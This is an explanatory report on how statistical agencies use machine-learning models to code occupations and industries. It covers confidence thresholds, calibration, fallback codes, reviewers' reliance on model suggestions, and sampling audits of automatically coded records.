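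A threshold chosen on familiar data can fail after such a fall. Suppose a tool accepts 40% of cases at a threshold of 0.95, and its scores are accurate on the data it learned from. On new data, it still accepts 40% of cases, but only 20% of all its codes are right. Even if every correct code scored above the threshold, half of the accepted codes would be wrong.

Two models that learned from the same old data may make the same mistakes on new data, so steady agreement between them, like steady coverage, is not evidence that the old threshold still works.

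Language models that work from an official index do not depend on a particular set of coded cases, but their confidence signals still need testing on each new source. Even a better signal cannot supply details that are missing from an answer. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a language model that codes occupations during the survey interview and asks about tasks, industry or qualifications if the job title is too vague to code confidently. Its reliability was comparable to that of trained coders. However, the model asks these questions only when it detects that a title is vague, so a respondent whose title it codes confidently but wrongly would not get the chance to correct it.

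## European and Australian coding systems: calibrated scores and broader codes

France's census also tries to get a codable answer while people are still filling in the form. Online, they can choose from a list of about 5,800 job titles that are more specific than most people's own words. For example, the list separates buyers in manufacturing from buyers in trade. A listed title, combined with employment status, position and firm size, determines one of 316 occupation codes. A model codes the remaining answers, and clerks recode those with the lowest scores. Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues, in *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census*, describe how Insee, the French statistical office, tested this design before its planned introduction in 2024.

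### Insee's census model

Insee's earlier autocoder used an index of about 100,000 job titles and a decision tree with more than 17,000 nodes. It coded 88% of answers and left the rest to clerks, and about 80% of the final codes were right. When France adopted a new list of occupations in 2020, Insee decided to train a model instead of rewriting the rules.

The 2021 census survey was postponed because of the pandemic, so Insee had census staff available to label the training data. They spent part of that year coding about 120,000 earlier answers under the new list. Two people coded each answer independently. If they disagreed, a third saw both codes and decided. The work took the equivalent of 55 full-time staff for three months. For employees' jobs, a coder's choice matched the final code only about 72% of the time. This figure probably overstates the coders' accuracy, because any code they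 agreed on became the final one.

The model estimates a separate probability for each code, and its score is the difference between the two highest. If these are 0.55 and 0.40, the score is 0.15, but if the second is only 0.05, the score is 0.50. The score is not the probability that the top code is correct.

| | Employees | Self-employed | Past occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.8% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
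| List and model together | 88.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Insee's target | 82% | 87% | 91% |
| List and model, paper forms only | 76.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The combined figures are projections. Leroy and colleagues assumed that 80% of online respondents would choose a listed title, as in the French labour force survey, that 35% of paper answers would match one, and that all of the resulting codes would be right. About two thirds of the codes for self-employed people depend on that last assumption. If only 3% of those codes were wrong, accuracy for this group would fall below the target.

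Accuracy for past occupations, which the census records for retired and unemployed people, was nine percentage points below the target, even though the model only had to choose a two-digit category. More than half of these test answers came from paper forms, compared with 30% for employees. That explains only part of the shortfall, since accuracy would still have been about 86% with the employees' share of paper forms. The model also used only two other facts about a past job, compared with six for an employee's current job, and learned from 7,500 labelled answers instead of 90,000.

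When people reviewed the 40% of employees' answers with the lowest scores, accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, slightly above all-human coding. This removed about one error for every six reviews. If two thirds of employees' answers can be coded from the list, people would review 40% of the rest, or about 13% of the total, which is close to the 12% that clerks already handled.

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the source of the answers. It coded only about 50% of labour force survey answers correctly. In an earlier experiment with the old occupation list, a model was four percentage points less accurate on census answers collected four years after its training data.

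### Checking whether scores mean what they say

If a model is calibrated, an agency can read the expected error rate from the score. A reliability diagram tests calibration. Staff take cases with known codes, group them by the model's score, and plot each group's average score on the horizontal axis against the share the model coded correctly on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, because the model is right less often than its scores imply. Tayebjee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Trust*, a presentation of Insee's recent work, places overconfident models above the diagonal, which is correct only if the axes are swapped.

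Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

**expected calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average score|**

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| Average score | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
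| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.50 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is (500 × 5 + 200 × 10 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 7 points.

A low calibration error does not make a score useful for choosing which cases to review. The model in the table is right 76.5% of the time. If it gave every case a score of 0.765, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores could not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the average. If 100 cooks and 100 welders all have a score of 0.75, and the model is right about every cook and half of the welders, the group looks perfectly calibrated.

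Insee has published a calibration check for another model, which assigns industry codes in the national business register. Insee needed this model because a new online portal let business owners describe their activities at length, and the share coded automatically under the old rules fell to 30%. Machine learning raised that share to 80%. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026) contrasts an old entry, "BAKERY", with a new one that begins "I am looking to developpe in the cleaning and maintainance of busines offices".

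Tayebjee, Couralet and colleagues tested the newest version on 300,000 descriptions and found that its scores closely matched its accuracy (*fastText, tout juste en production et déjà obsolète*). But Couralet and Tayebjee (2025) warn in *torchTextClassifiers* that the training labels came from earlier autocoders and are "not necessarily reliable". If the test labels also came from those systems, the scores may only show how often the model matches them, including their mistakes.

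### Temperature scaling

Tayebjee recommends temperature scaling as one way to repair calibration without retraining the model. Before a typical neural network gives probabilities, it calculates a raw number *z* for each code. Temperature scaling divides all of these numbers by the same constant, *T*:

**P(code k) = e^(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ ÷ T), summed over all codes j**

A temperature *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. Staff use labelled cases kept out of training to choose the value of *T* that gives the correct codes the highest probabilities overall.

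Suppose every case in the table above has only two plausible codes. A temperature of 1.5 lowers the scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 to about 0.88, 0.76 and 0.64, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. The calibration error falls from 7 points to less than 3.

Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.90, the agency would accept 500 cases before rescaling and none afterwards. Lowering the threshold to 0.81 would bring back the same 500 cases, with the same 50 errors. The benefit is that the agency can now use the scores in Chow's cost-based rule.

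Rescaling a model's scores cannot fix a confident error. In one of Tayebjee's examples, a model gives "software developer" a probability of 0.97 when the right code is "data entry clerk". If those are the only two plausible codes, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the score to 0.91, so the wrong code still ranks first and still exceeds a threshold of 0.90. Every correct answer that scored 0.97 also drops to 0.91. If the new scores are calibrated, there are about ten such answers for each error, so raising the threshold to catch one error would mean reviewing about 11 cases. The agency needs evidence beyond the score, such as a second model that makes different mistakes.

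With hundreds of codes, rescaling can also change how cases rank by top score. Suppose one case has a top score of 0.70, with the other 0.30 spread evenly over 30 codes. Another has a top score of 0.60, with the other 0.40 on a single code. At a temperature of 1.5, the first case's top score falls to 0.36, while the second's falls only to 0.57. The new order may be better or worse, so the agency should compare risk–coverage curves before and after rescaling.

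Tayebjee also recommends isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an accuracy estimated from labelled cases and never gives a higher score a lower estimate. It can correct overconfidence in one range of scores and underconfidence in another, but it cannot move a wrong answer below a right one that had a lower score.

### Giving a broader code

A model may give the detailed code a low score but its broader group a fairly high one. Insee's 2026 design therefore uses one network to make a separate prediction from the answer at each level of the classification, and each level has its own threshold. If the score for the four-digit code is too low, the system tries three digits, and then two.

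In another of Tayebjee's examples, the model codes a midwife as a nurse with a probability of 0.52. The table shows such a case at each level of the international classification of occupations. The description, "CARE OF MOTHERS AND BABIES, MATERNITY WARD", and all scores except the 0.52 are invented. The threshold is 0.80 at every level.

| Level | Codes available | Model's first choice | Score | Result |
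|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 436 | Nursing professionals (2221) | 0.52 | Too low |
| Three digits | 130 | Nursing and midwifery professionals (222) | 0.93 | Accepted |
| Two digits | 43 | Health professionals (22) | 0.97 | Not needed |

The system gives code 222, which is correct but less detailed. Without the fallback, it would have to send the case to a clerk or publish a code that is probably wrong.

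Falling back to a broader code works only if that code covers all the competing codes. The one-word answer "NURSE" could mean a nursing professional (2221) or a nursing associate professional (3221), and these differ in the first digit. Even with two-digit codes, the model would still have to choose between health professionals and health associate professionals. OPERAG's confusion of bookkeepers with accounting clerks also involves codes that differ in the first digit.

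Users of the statistics lose detail, and they may lose more for some occupations than for others. Suppose code 222 covers 900 nurses and 100 midwives, and the system gives the broader code to 5% of the nurses and 40% of the midwives. The file then has 855 nurses, 60 midwives and 85 people with no detailed code. Midwives are 6.6% of the people with a detailed code, although they are 10% of the whole group. Dividing the 85 people in the same proportions as those with detailed codes would raise the estimate only to about 66 midwives. Clerks could correct the totals by coding a random sample of the 85, as Statistics Sweden did with vague answers in 1975, but a researcher looking for individual midwives would still miss 40 of them.

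A broader code is a good choice if the answer is vague, since a clerk could not do better. Insee likewise told its coders in 2021 to use a one-, two- or three-digit code if the form did not support a fuller one. But a model may also be unsure only because it has seen few examples of a job that a clerk would recognise. A low score does not distinguish between these cases, so falling back to a broader code could remove detail that a review would have preserved.

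Tayebjee gives no test results for the fallback. The conference abstract, *From Accuracy to Trust* (2026), also proposes a training method that uses the hierarchy to improve calibration. It further proposes conformal prediction, which can give a set of possible codes with a guaranteed error rate. An agency that adopts the design should report coverage separately for each level. Otherwise, a system that gives many two-digit codes will appear to automate more than one that gives only complete codes.

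### Coverage in the UK and a European project

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) compared its rule-based autocoder with a logistic regression on cases that experts had already coded. The regression used a single threshold of 0.6 for the census and the Labour Force Survey, and a separate threshold for each code in the other surveys.

| Occupation data | Coverage, old tool | Accuracy of accepted codes, old tool | Coverage, regression | Accuracy of accepted codes, regression |
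|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 62% | 86% | 73% | 95% |
| Labour Force Survey | 59% | 84% | 70% | 96% |
| COVID-19 Infection Survey | 47% | 98% | 66% | 90% |
| Earnings survey | 56% | 87% | 67% | 87% |
| Survey of graduates | 45% | 77% | 48% | 81% |

For the census, ONS estimates that a threshold of 0.9 would give nearly 100% accuracy at about 50% coverage. Lowering it to 0.6 therefore adds 23 automatically coded cases in every 100, of which between three and four are wrong, an error rate of about 16%. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how often clerks would miscode those cases, which ONS did not measure.

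Staff set the separate thresholds using data from the UK census and the Labour Force Survey, with nearly the same procedure as the 1990 US census. The thresholds missed their target on all three of the other surveys. ONS gives that target as 95% in one place and 97.5% in another. ONS suggests that accuracy fell because the data came from different sources, which fits the US Census Bureau's finding that scores differed between its census and survey data. Even on the original sources, separate thresholds gave results similar to those from a single threshold.

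Coverage was much lower in AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning for official statistics. It coded 38% of occupation entries and 13% of industry entries automatically. The system accepts a code if the entry closely matches a known text or if a neural network gives the code a high probability. The project set the text-matching threshold at 0.91 to keep the error rate below 3–4%, which is about the error rate of manual coding.

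The 0.91 measures text similarity, so it cannot be compared with a probability of 0.91. The manual error rate is also a doubtful standard, because entries that closely match a known text are probably easy for clerks too. The 3–4% figure is far below the disagreement rate among Insee's coders, so it may come from easier material or a more lenient measure.

The project attributes the poor result for industry to its 701 codes, the small training set of about 13,000 entries, and the many entries that fit several codes. Among entries that text matching had not coded, the model's five best guesses included the right industry 72% of the time and the right occupation 93% of the time. Results also depended on who wrote the answers. For occupation, the figure was 95% in an earnings survey that professional staff complete, but 76% in the labour force survey, which members of the public answer.

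### Recoding the business registers

European countries are also recoding their business registers to NACE Rev. 2.1, the new version of the EU's industry classification. In France, Insee has more than 14 million entries to recode. Of the 732 old codes, 551 have a single equivalent in the new list, so a program can convert them directly. Each of the other 181 has between two and 38 possible new codes. These are a quarter of the old codes but cover 1.4 million of the 2.7 million entries in the newer register data.

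Experts had recoded about 27,000 of these ambiguous entries by hand, too few to train a new model, so Insee used language models to code more entries. In one version, the model receives the business description, the old code and the new codes that could replace it, and either chooses a new code or flags the description as too vague. Insee combined the outputs of several models, built a training set of about two million entries, and trained a new classifier that performed about as well as the old one.

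If the old code is wrong, the right new code may not be on the list. Insee uses the language model to check whether the old code fits the description, which could catch some of these cases. The direct conversions have no such check, so an entry whose wrong old code has a single equivalent gets the wrong new code, with no score that could flag it for review.

Sweden can tolerate fewer such errors because its authorities use the register for administration as well as statistics, so each company's code has to be right. *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025) explains that Statistics Sweden used to have several people repeat the recoding but may no longer have the resources to do this for every code. Its new process runs models on the whole register and combines their results with manual coding.

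### One threshold for many users in Australia

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) runs an occupation coder that other organisations can call from their own software. The service went live in October 2025. APSC's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* reports that six government agencies and eight other organisations were using the trial version in September. Queensland's statistical office said it coded 100,000 records in five minutes, work that had taken its staff weeks.

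ABS's *WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide* (2025) describes a single confidence threshold for all users but doesn't give its value. For a single record, the service returns nothing if no code reaches the threshold. For a large batch, it looks for the best match starting with six-digit codes and moving up to broader ones, as far as one digit, much like Insee's fallback. If it cannot code a record in the batch, it offers up to three suggestions.

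One threshold cannot suit every user, because errors matter more to some users than to others. A website that shows people a suggested code and lets them correct it can tolerate more errors than an agency that uses the code to decide who qualifies for a programme. Users who want fewer errors can apply a stricter threshold, since the service returns its confidence scores. Users cannot easily choose a looser threshold for single records, because the service withholds all results if no code meets its own threshold.

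The scores may also mean different things for different users. ABS trained the model only on census answers, and the service treats every text as describing a job. It codes "prisoner" as a correctional officer and "student" as a student services adviser. That approach may be reasonable in a survey of workers, but it could produce many such errors on a form that also collects answers from people without jobs.

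In iTnews' *ABS "extensively" tests AWS-based occupation autocoder for June launch* (2025), an ABS manager said tests had shown that about 95% of records could be coded automatically. This is far above the European figures, but the report does not include how many of the codes were right or whether a one-digit code counted. ABS's *Registration and Terms of Use* (2025) does not claim that the codes are accurate and leaves users responsible for reviewing and verifying them. Verifying them requires a sample of the user's own records with reliable codes, which a small agency that has never employed coding clerks is unlikely to have.

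## Occupation suggestions and breast screening: what reviewers do with a model's output

When the Australian service cannot code a record in a batch, it suggests up to three codes for a person to choose from. Suggestions save a reviewer from searching a long list of codes, but they can lead the reviewer to a wrong one, as the first clerk's code often did in dependent verification. Experiments with expert coders and radiologists give some idea of how large these effects are.

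### Two ways to count the work saved

OPERAS, an earlier program from the OPERAG team, suggests codes for job descriptions and scores each suggestion. Users can let it accept every code that scores above a threshold. In *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2023) estimated how much work this would save at a threshold of 95% by multiplying the share of codes above the threshold by the share of those that matched experts' codes.

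| Classification | Codes scoring above 95% | Right among those | Estimated work saved | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French industry list | 57.4% | 97.0% | 55.7% | 55% |
| French occupation list | 43.1% | 94.5% | 40.7% | 49% |
| International occupation list, 1988 | 21.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 52% |
| International occupation list, 1968 | 20.7% | 95.4% | 19.7% | 49% |

The last column follows from the published figures and each model's overall accuracy.

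The estimates don't quite measure how much work coders do. If nobody reviews the accepted codes, coders skip 43.1% of the French occupation codes, not 40.7%, and about 24 wrong codes per 1,000 stay in the file. Someone would have to check all 431 accepted codes in every 1,000 to find those 24.

The French savings would probably be smaller in practice, because each job needs both an industry code and an occupation code. Both scores were above 95% for only 31% of jobs, and a coder would have to review the rest. The team also left out entries with missing or incomplete codes, which removed more than half of the industry data. Many of those descriptions were too vague for a full code, so including them would probably have lowered coverage.

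Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, then timed people working with the suggestions. They recruited five French expert coders with six months to 15 years of experience, and drew two samples of 326 job descriptions from a large French health study. To make the samples equally difficult, they paired descriptions with the same or similar occupation codes. Each coder coded one sample in a spreadsheet and the other in OPERAS, which showed three suggestions for each code, with their scores. Two coders started with the spreadsheet and three with OPERAS.

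The median time per job fell from 60.8 seconds to 38, which is the 37.5% reduction in workload that Langezaal and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper on OPERAG. But total working time depends on the mean, which fell by 25%, from 83.5 seconds to 62.9. The proportional saving was smaller on descriptions that took a long time to code. One coder's median fell by 55%, but their mean fell by only 20%.

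None of the coders used automatic acceptance. They checked every suggestion whatever its score, which Langezaal and coauthors attribute to a lack of trust in a program new to them. The 25% saving therefore comes from suggestions alone, and automatically accepting codes above a score threshold could add to it. If the program coded 31% of jobs automatically and suggestions cut the time for the rest by 25%, total work would fall by about 48%. This estimate is optimistic, because the program would take over the jobs that people already code fastest.

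### Were the faster codes as good?

To test validity, the team compared how often coders used each broad code with and without OPERAS, and found no significant difference. This is a weak test, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, and mix-ups within a broad group do not change them.

A better test compares the coders' choices with the codes the health study's experts assigned earlier. The table gives average kappas for the most detailed codes.

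| Agreement | Spreadsheet | OPERAS |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, between coders | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Occupation, with the earlier codes | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Industry, between coders | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Industry, with the earlier codes | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Agreement with the earlier codes rose slightly, so the suggestions did no harm by this measure. However, the measure favours OPERAS, which was trained on codes assigned in the same health study. The 2025 paper does not state whether the team excluded the 652 test descriptions from the training data. If it did not, some suggestions may have repeated the earlier codes. Even if it did, the model had probably learned the earlier coders' habits and reproduced them in its suggestions.

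Two coders who see the same three suggestions are more likely to choose the same code, whether or not it is right, so higher agreement between coders is not evidence of accuracy.

The coders changed between 34% and 44% of the suggested occupation codes and between 45% and 57% of the industry codes. (Two coders have identical rates for both, which may be a reporting error.) Langezaal and coauthors conclude that wrong suggestions did not influence the final choices, but these rates cannot show that. If 320 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and a coder changes 340, the coder may have changed 300 wrong ones and 40 right ones, or 200 wrong ones and 140 right ones. In the second case, the coder kept 120 wrong suggestions. A direct test would count how often coders kept suggestions that were wrong according to the gold standard.

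### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' planned experiment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics designed an experiment that would have measured this more directly. Kaplan's plan, which seems to date from 2015, was to recruit 1,260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The Bureau had too few coders for a large experiment, and it worried that coders who disliked an early version might never try suggestions again.

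Each participant would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose the worker's job title from a list of ten. A control group of 60 would work without suggestions. The others would see three suggested titles for each case, in 12 groups of 100 that differed in three respects:

- The instructions described the program either as highly accurate or as still being tested and likely to make some mistakes.
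- Each suggestion came with a probability, a rank or nothing.
- The suggestions appeared either before the participant's first choice or after it, with a chance to change the answer.

In half of the cases, the probabilities or ranks would be misleading. For example, the program might rank "firefighter" last for someone who spends most of the day putting out fires. Comparing the groups on these cases would show whether a score makes people more likely to follow a bad suggestion, and whether answering first makes them less likely to. The plan also varied how similar the three titles were and whether the report described the worker's duties.

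The correct title seems to have been among the three suggestions in every case, so the experiment would not have shown what people do when every suggestion is wrong. Real programs often leave out the correct title, as OPERAG did. The participants were also not trained coders, although the Bureau expected trained coders to show similar biases.

The Bureau does not appear to have published any results. By the 2019 survey its autocoder was assigning most occupation codes, so clerks had far fewer to choose, with or without suggestions.

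### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Medicine has more evidence on this question. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In some, their accuracy fell sharply when the program gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats these findings as tentative because they come from single studies or designs with important limitations.

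Doctors may also ignore right answers. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that reviewers may gain very little from a model that performs much better than they do.

Language models can also explain their choices, and Langezaal and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning may persuade an expert to accept a wrong code. They did not test this.

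Whether suggestions help depends on how often the model is right and on what people do in each case:

**accuracy with suggestions = (share of suggestions that are right × share of those kept) + (share that are wrong × share of those corrected)**

For the codes that a 95% threshold would defer, the top OPERAS suggestion was right about half the time. Suppose clerks get 650 of 1,000 such cases right without suggestions. Suppose also that, with suggestions, they keep 480 of the 500 right ones and correct 200 of the 500 wrong ones. They then get 680 cases right, 30 more than without suggestions, even though they fail to correct 300 wrong suggestions.

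Suppose the agency uses the same program on a new survey, where only 300 suggestions are right. If the clerks trust it as much as before, they keep 288 right suggestions and correct 280 of the wrong ones. That makes 568 right codes, 82 fewer than they would get without the program.

At these rates, suggestions help only if the model is right more than about 45% of the time. An agency could therefore use the score to decide whether to show a suggestion, instead of leaving clerks to interpret a percentage. There is little evidence that showing people the score improves their decisions. Every coder in the OPERAS experiment saw the scores, so it had no comparison group without them.

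### A trial with almost 106,000 women

Breast screening provides a much larger test of people working with a model's output. In the standard Swedish procedure, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

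In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the program's output. Every examination still had a human reader, unlike an accepted case in occupation coding. AJMC, a medical news outlet, quotes Gommers as saying that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

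| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity was equal in both groups, so roughly 1.5% of women without cancer in each group had a false alarm.

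### Later cancers as a delayed check

Gommers and colleagues define an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed and that later caused symptoms. Interval cancers therefore provide a way to check for missed tumours without rereading the images, including in women whose examinations had only one reader. Occupation coding has no equivalent check, because nothing happens to a wrongly coded worker that would reveal the mistake.

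The check is slow and imperfect. Some interval cancers were too small to see at the time of screening or had not yet developed. To distinguish these from misses, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and class each mammogram as a miss, as showing minimal signs, or as truly clear. The check can also fail to reveal a missed tumour that grows slowly, because it may cause no symptoms before the next screening.

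Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not greatly increase interval cancers, but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

The clearer rise in sensitivity needs careful reading too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

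**6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%**

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (1.76 per 1,000 women), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them earlier may have helped the women, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

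### Routing and assistance together

Most examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the readers, unlike those in the other group, saw the program's output. The trial cannot show how much each difference contributed. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one in which the score determined the number of readers but the radiologists could not see the output, and another in which two radiologists read every examination with the output in view.

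The reduction in work probably came mainly from routing, because most examinations no longer had a second reader. Removing that reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the extra cancers were probably found mainly because of assistance.

Studies of AI assistance without routing fit this guess. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which one radiologist read each examination. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In a reader study cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, assistance raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. Subtracting these results from the Swedish ones would not isolate the effect of routing, because the settings differed too much.

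Routing may also have led to some missed cancers, an effect hidden by the benefit of assistance. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. A second reader might have caught some of those cancers, though many may not have been visible.

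### When to show the machine's answer

ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, kept its radiologists from seeing the AI result while they read. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold then went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. This arrangement resembles showing reviewers suggestions after they give a first answer.

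An agency could organise occupation coding in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 deferred cases, clerks working alone get 650 right and the model gets 500 right. Suppose both are right in 400 cases and choose the same wrong code in 100. The clerks and the model then differ in 500 cases, and a clerk who has already answered spends 15 seconds reviewing each of these. In the 100 cases where only the model is right, clerks switch to its code 60 times. In the 250 where only the clerk is right, they wrongly switch 25 times. The other times in the table use the means from the OPERAS experiment.

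| When clerks see the suggestion | Right codes | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 650 | 23 hours |
| At once | 680 | 17 hours |
| After a first answer, if the codes differ | 685 | 25 hours |

The number of correct codes depends on invented rates, so the small difference between the last two rows means little. The difference in time is more reliable, because a clerk who has to answer before seeing the model's suggestion saves no time on the initial coding.

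Showing suggestions immediately also hides some of the model's errors. In the example, clerks fail to correct 300 wrong suggestions. Suppose they accept 250 of these and replace the other 50 with different wrong codes. Their final codes then match the model's in 730 cases, so a model that is right half of the time appears to be 73% accurate. If the agency trains the next model on these codes, it will also learn from the 250 accepted errors. Having clerks choose a code before they see the suggestion avoids this problem and lets the agency count how often a suggestion changes a right code to a wrong one.

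A clerk who codes an answer without seeing the model's suggestion can still make the same mistake as the model, so blind review will miss some errors. He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, found that the estimated errors of a statistical model and a human coder were about as closely correlated as those of two human coders.

Constant use of suggestions may also weaken people's ability to work without them. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. Other changes could explain the fall, but if an agency always shows suggestions, its coders could lose the skill they need for blind checks.

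An agency could show suggestions immediately in most deferred cases and hide them in a random 5%. If experts then coded a sample from both groups, the agency could measure whether the suggestions make its clerks more or less accurate.

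## Auditing the cases that no one reviewed

An agency could use an experiment of this kind to learn how well its clerks handle deferred cases, but not how often the model is wrong in the cases it codes itself. Suppose the model gives every "sanitation worker" the code for refuse collectors with a confidence score of 0.98, including those who mop floors in gyms. None of these cases reaches a clerk, so the clerks could work carefully for years without discovering the mistake.

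To check the accepted cases, the agency has to draw a random sample of them and have people recode them without seeing the machine's codes. Extrapolating from the deferred cases would assume what the agency wants to check. Even if deferred answers with a score of 0.70 turn out to be right 70% of the time, accepted answers with a score of 0.98 could be right less than 98% of the time, because the machine can give a wrong answer a high score.

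### How many cases to audit

In a simple random sample, every accepted case has the same chance of selection. For a 95% margin of error, the agency needs

**sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²**

If the error rate is about 5% and the agency wants to know it to within one percentage point, it needs to check about 1,825 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 7,300. The size of the file makes little difference. An agency with two million accepted cases needs to check about 1,825, and one with 20,000 needs about 1,670.

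The French experts who tested OPERAS took 83.5 seconds per job on average without suggestions. At that speed, one person could audit 1,825 cases in about 42 hours. A sample of 90 records, the size the National Center for Health Statistics used when deciding whether to accept a clerk's batch, would be too small because its margin of error would be 4.5 percentage points.

Finding no errors in a small sample does not show that the file has few errors. If the true error rate were 1%, about 5% of samples of 300 cases would contain no errors, so a sample without errors does not rule out a rate of about 1%. In a file with a million accepted cases, that rate would mean 10,000 wrong codes.

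### Sampling more where errors are likely

In a simple random sample, auditors spend most of their time on easy cases. An agency can instead divide the accepted cases into groups, called strata, by score and code, and draw a separate random sample from each. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, it should make each sample proportional to

**cases in the stratum × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))**

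The error rates for this calculation can come from an earlier audit or, for the first audit, from the model's scores. The following invented example has 100,000 accepted cases and assumes that the auditors find exactly as many errors as expected.

| Stratum | Accepted cases | Error rate | Cases audited | Cases each one represents | Errors found | Estimated errors in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
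| Score of 0.95 or more | 70,000 | 1% | 500 | 140 | 5 | 700 |
| Score below 0.95 | 25,000 | 10% | 450 | 56 | 45 | 2,500 |
| Difficult codes, any score | 5,000 | 36% | 150 | 33 | 54 | 1,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 5% | 1,100 | – | 104 | 5,000 |

The unweighted error rate in the sample is 9.5%, but cases had different chances of selection, so the agency weights each one by the inverse of its chance. An audited case in the top stratum had a 1 in 140 chance of selection, so it counts as 140 cases. The weighted estimate is 5,000 errors, or 5%.

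The stratified sample of 1,100 cases has a margin of error of 1.0 percentage point. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 1.3 points, and the agency would need 1,825 cases to reduce it to one point. Stratifying therefore reduces the number of cases to review by about 40%. The stratified sample also includes 150 cases from the difficult codes, whereas a simple random sample of 1,100 would include about 55.

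The agency should not audit too few high-scoring cases. If it audited only 50 cases from the top stratum, it would have a 60% chance of finding no errors, even though the stratum contains 700 errors. If it found one error, it would estimate that the stratum contains 1,400, twice the true number.

The formula also treats all errors alike. An agency can audit more cases in codes where mistakes do more harm, such as occupations that qualify people for compensation, if it adjusts the weights. But auditing the cases that the machine coded as welders can only find people wrongly coded as welders. To find the welders it missed, auditors need cases from the codes that the machine tends to confuse with welding, or cases in which "welder" was the second-ranked code.

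### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the machine is wrong in 3% of accepted cases and the auditor in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 audited cases, the results would be:

| | Auditor right | Auditor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 9,215 | 485 |
| Machine wrong | 285 | 15 |

The auditor and the machine disagree in 770 cases where one of them is right, and in up to 15 more where both are wrong but chose different codes, for a disagreement rate of up to 7.85%. An agency that counted every disagreement as a machine error would report more than twice the machine's true error rate, because most of the disagreements come from the auditor's mistakes.

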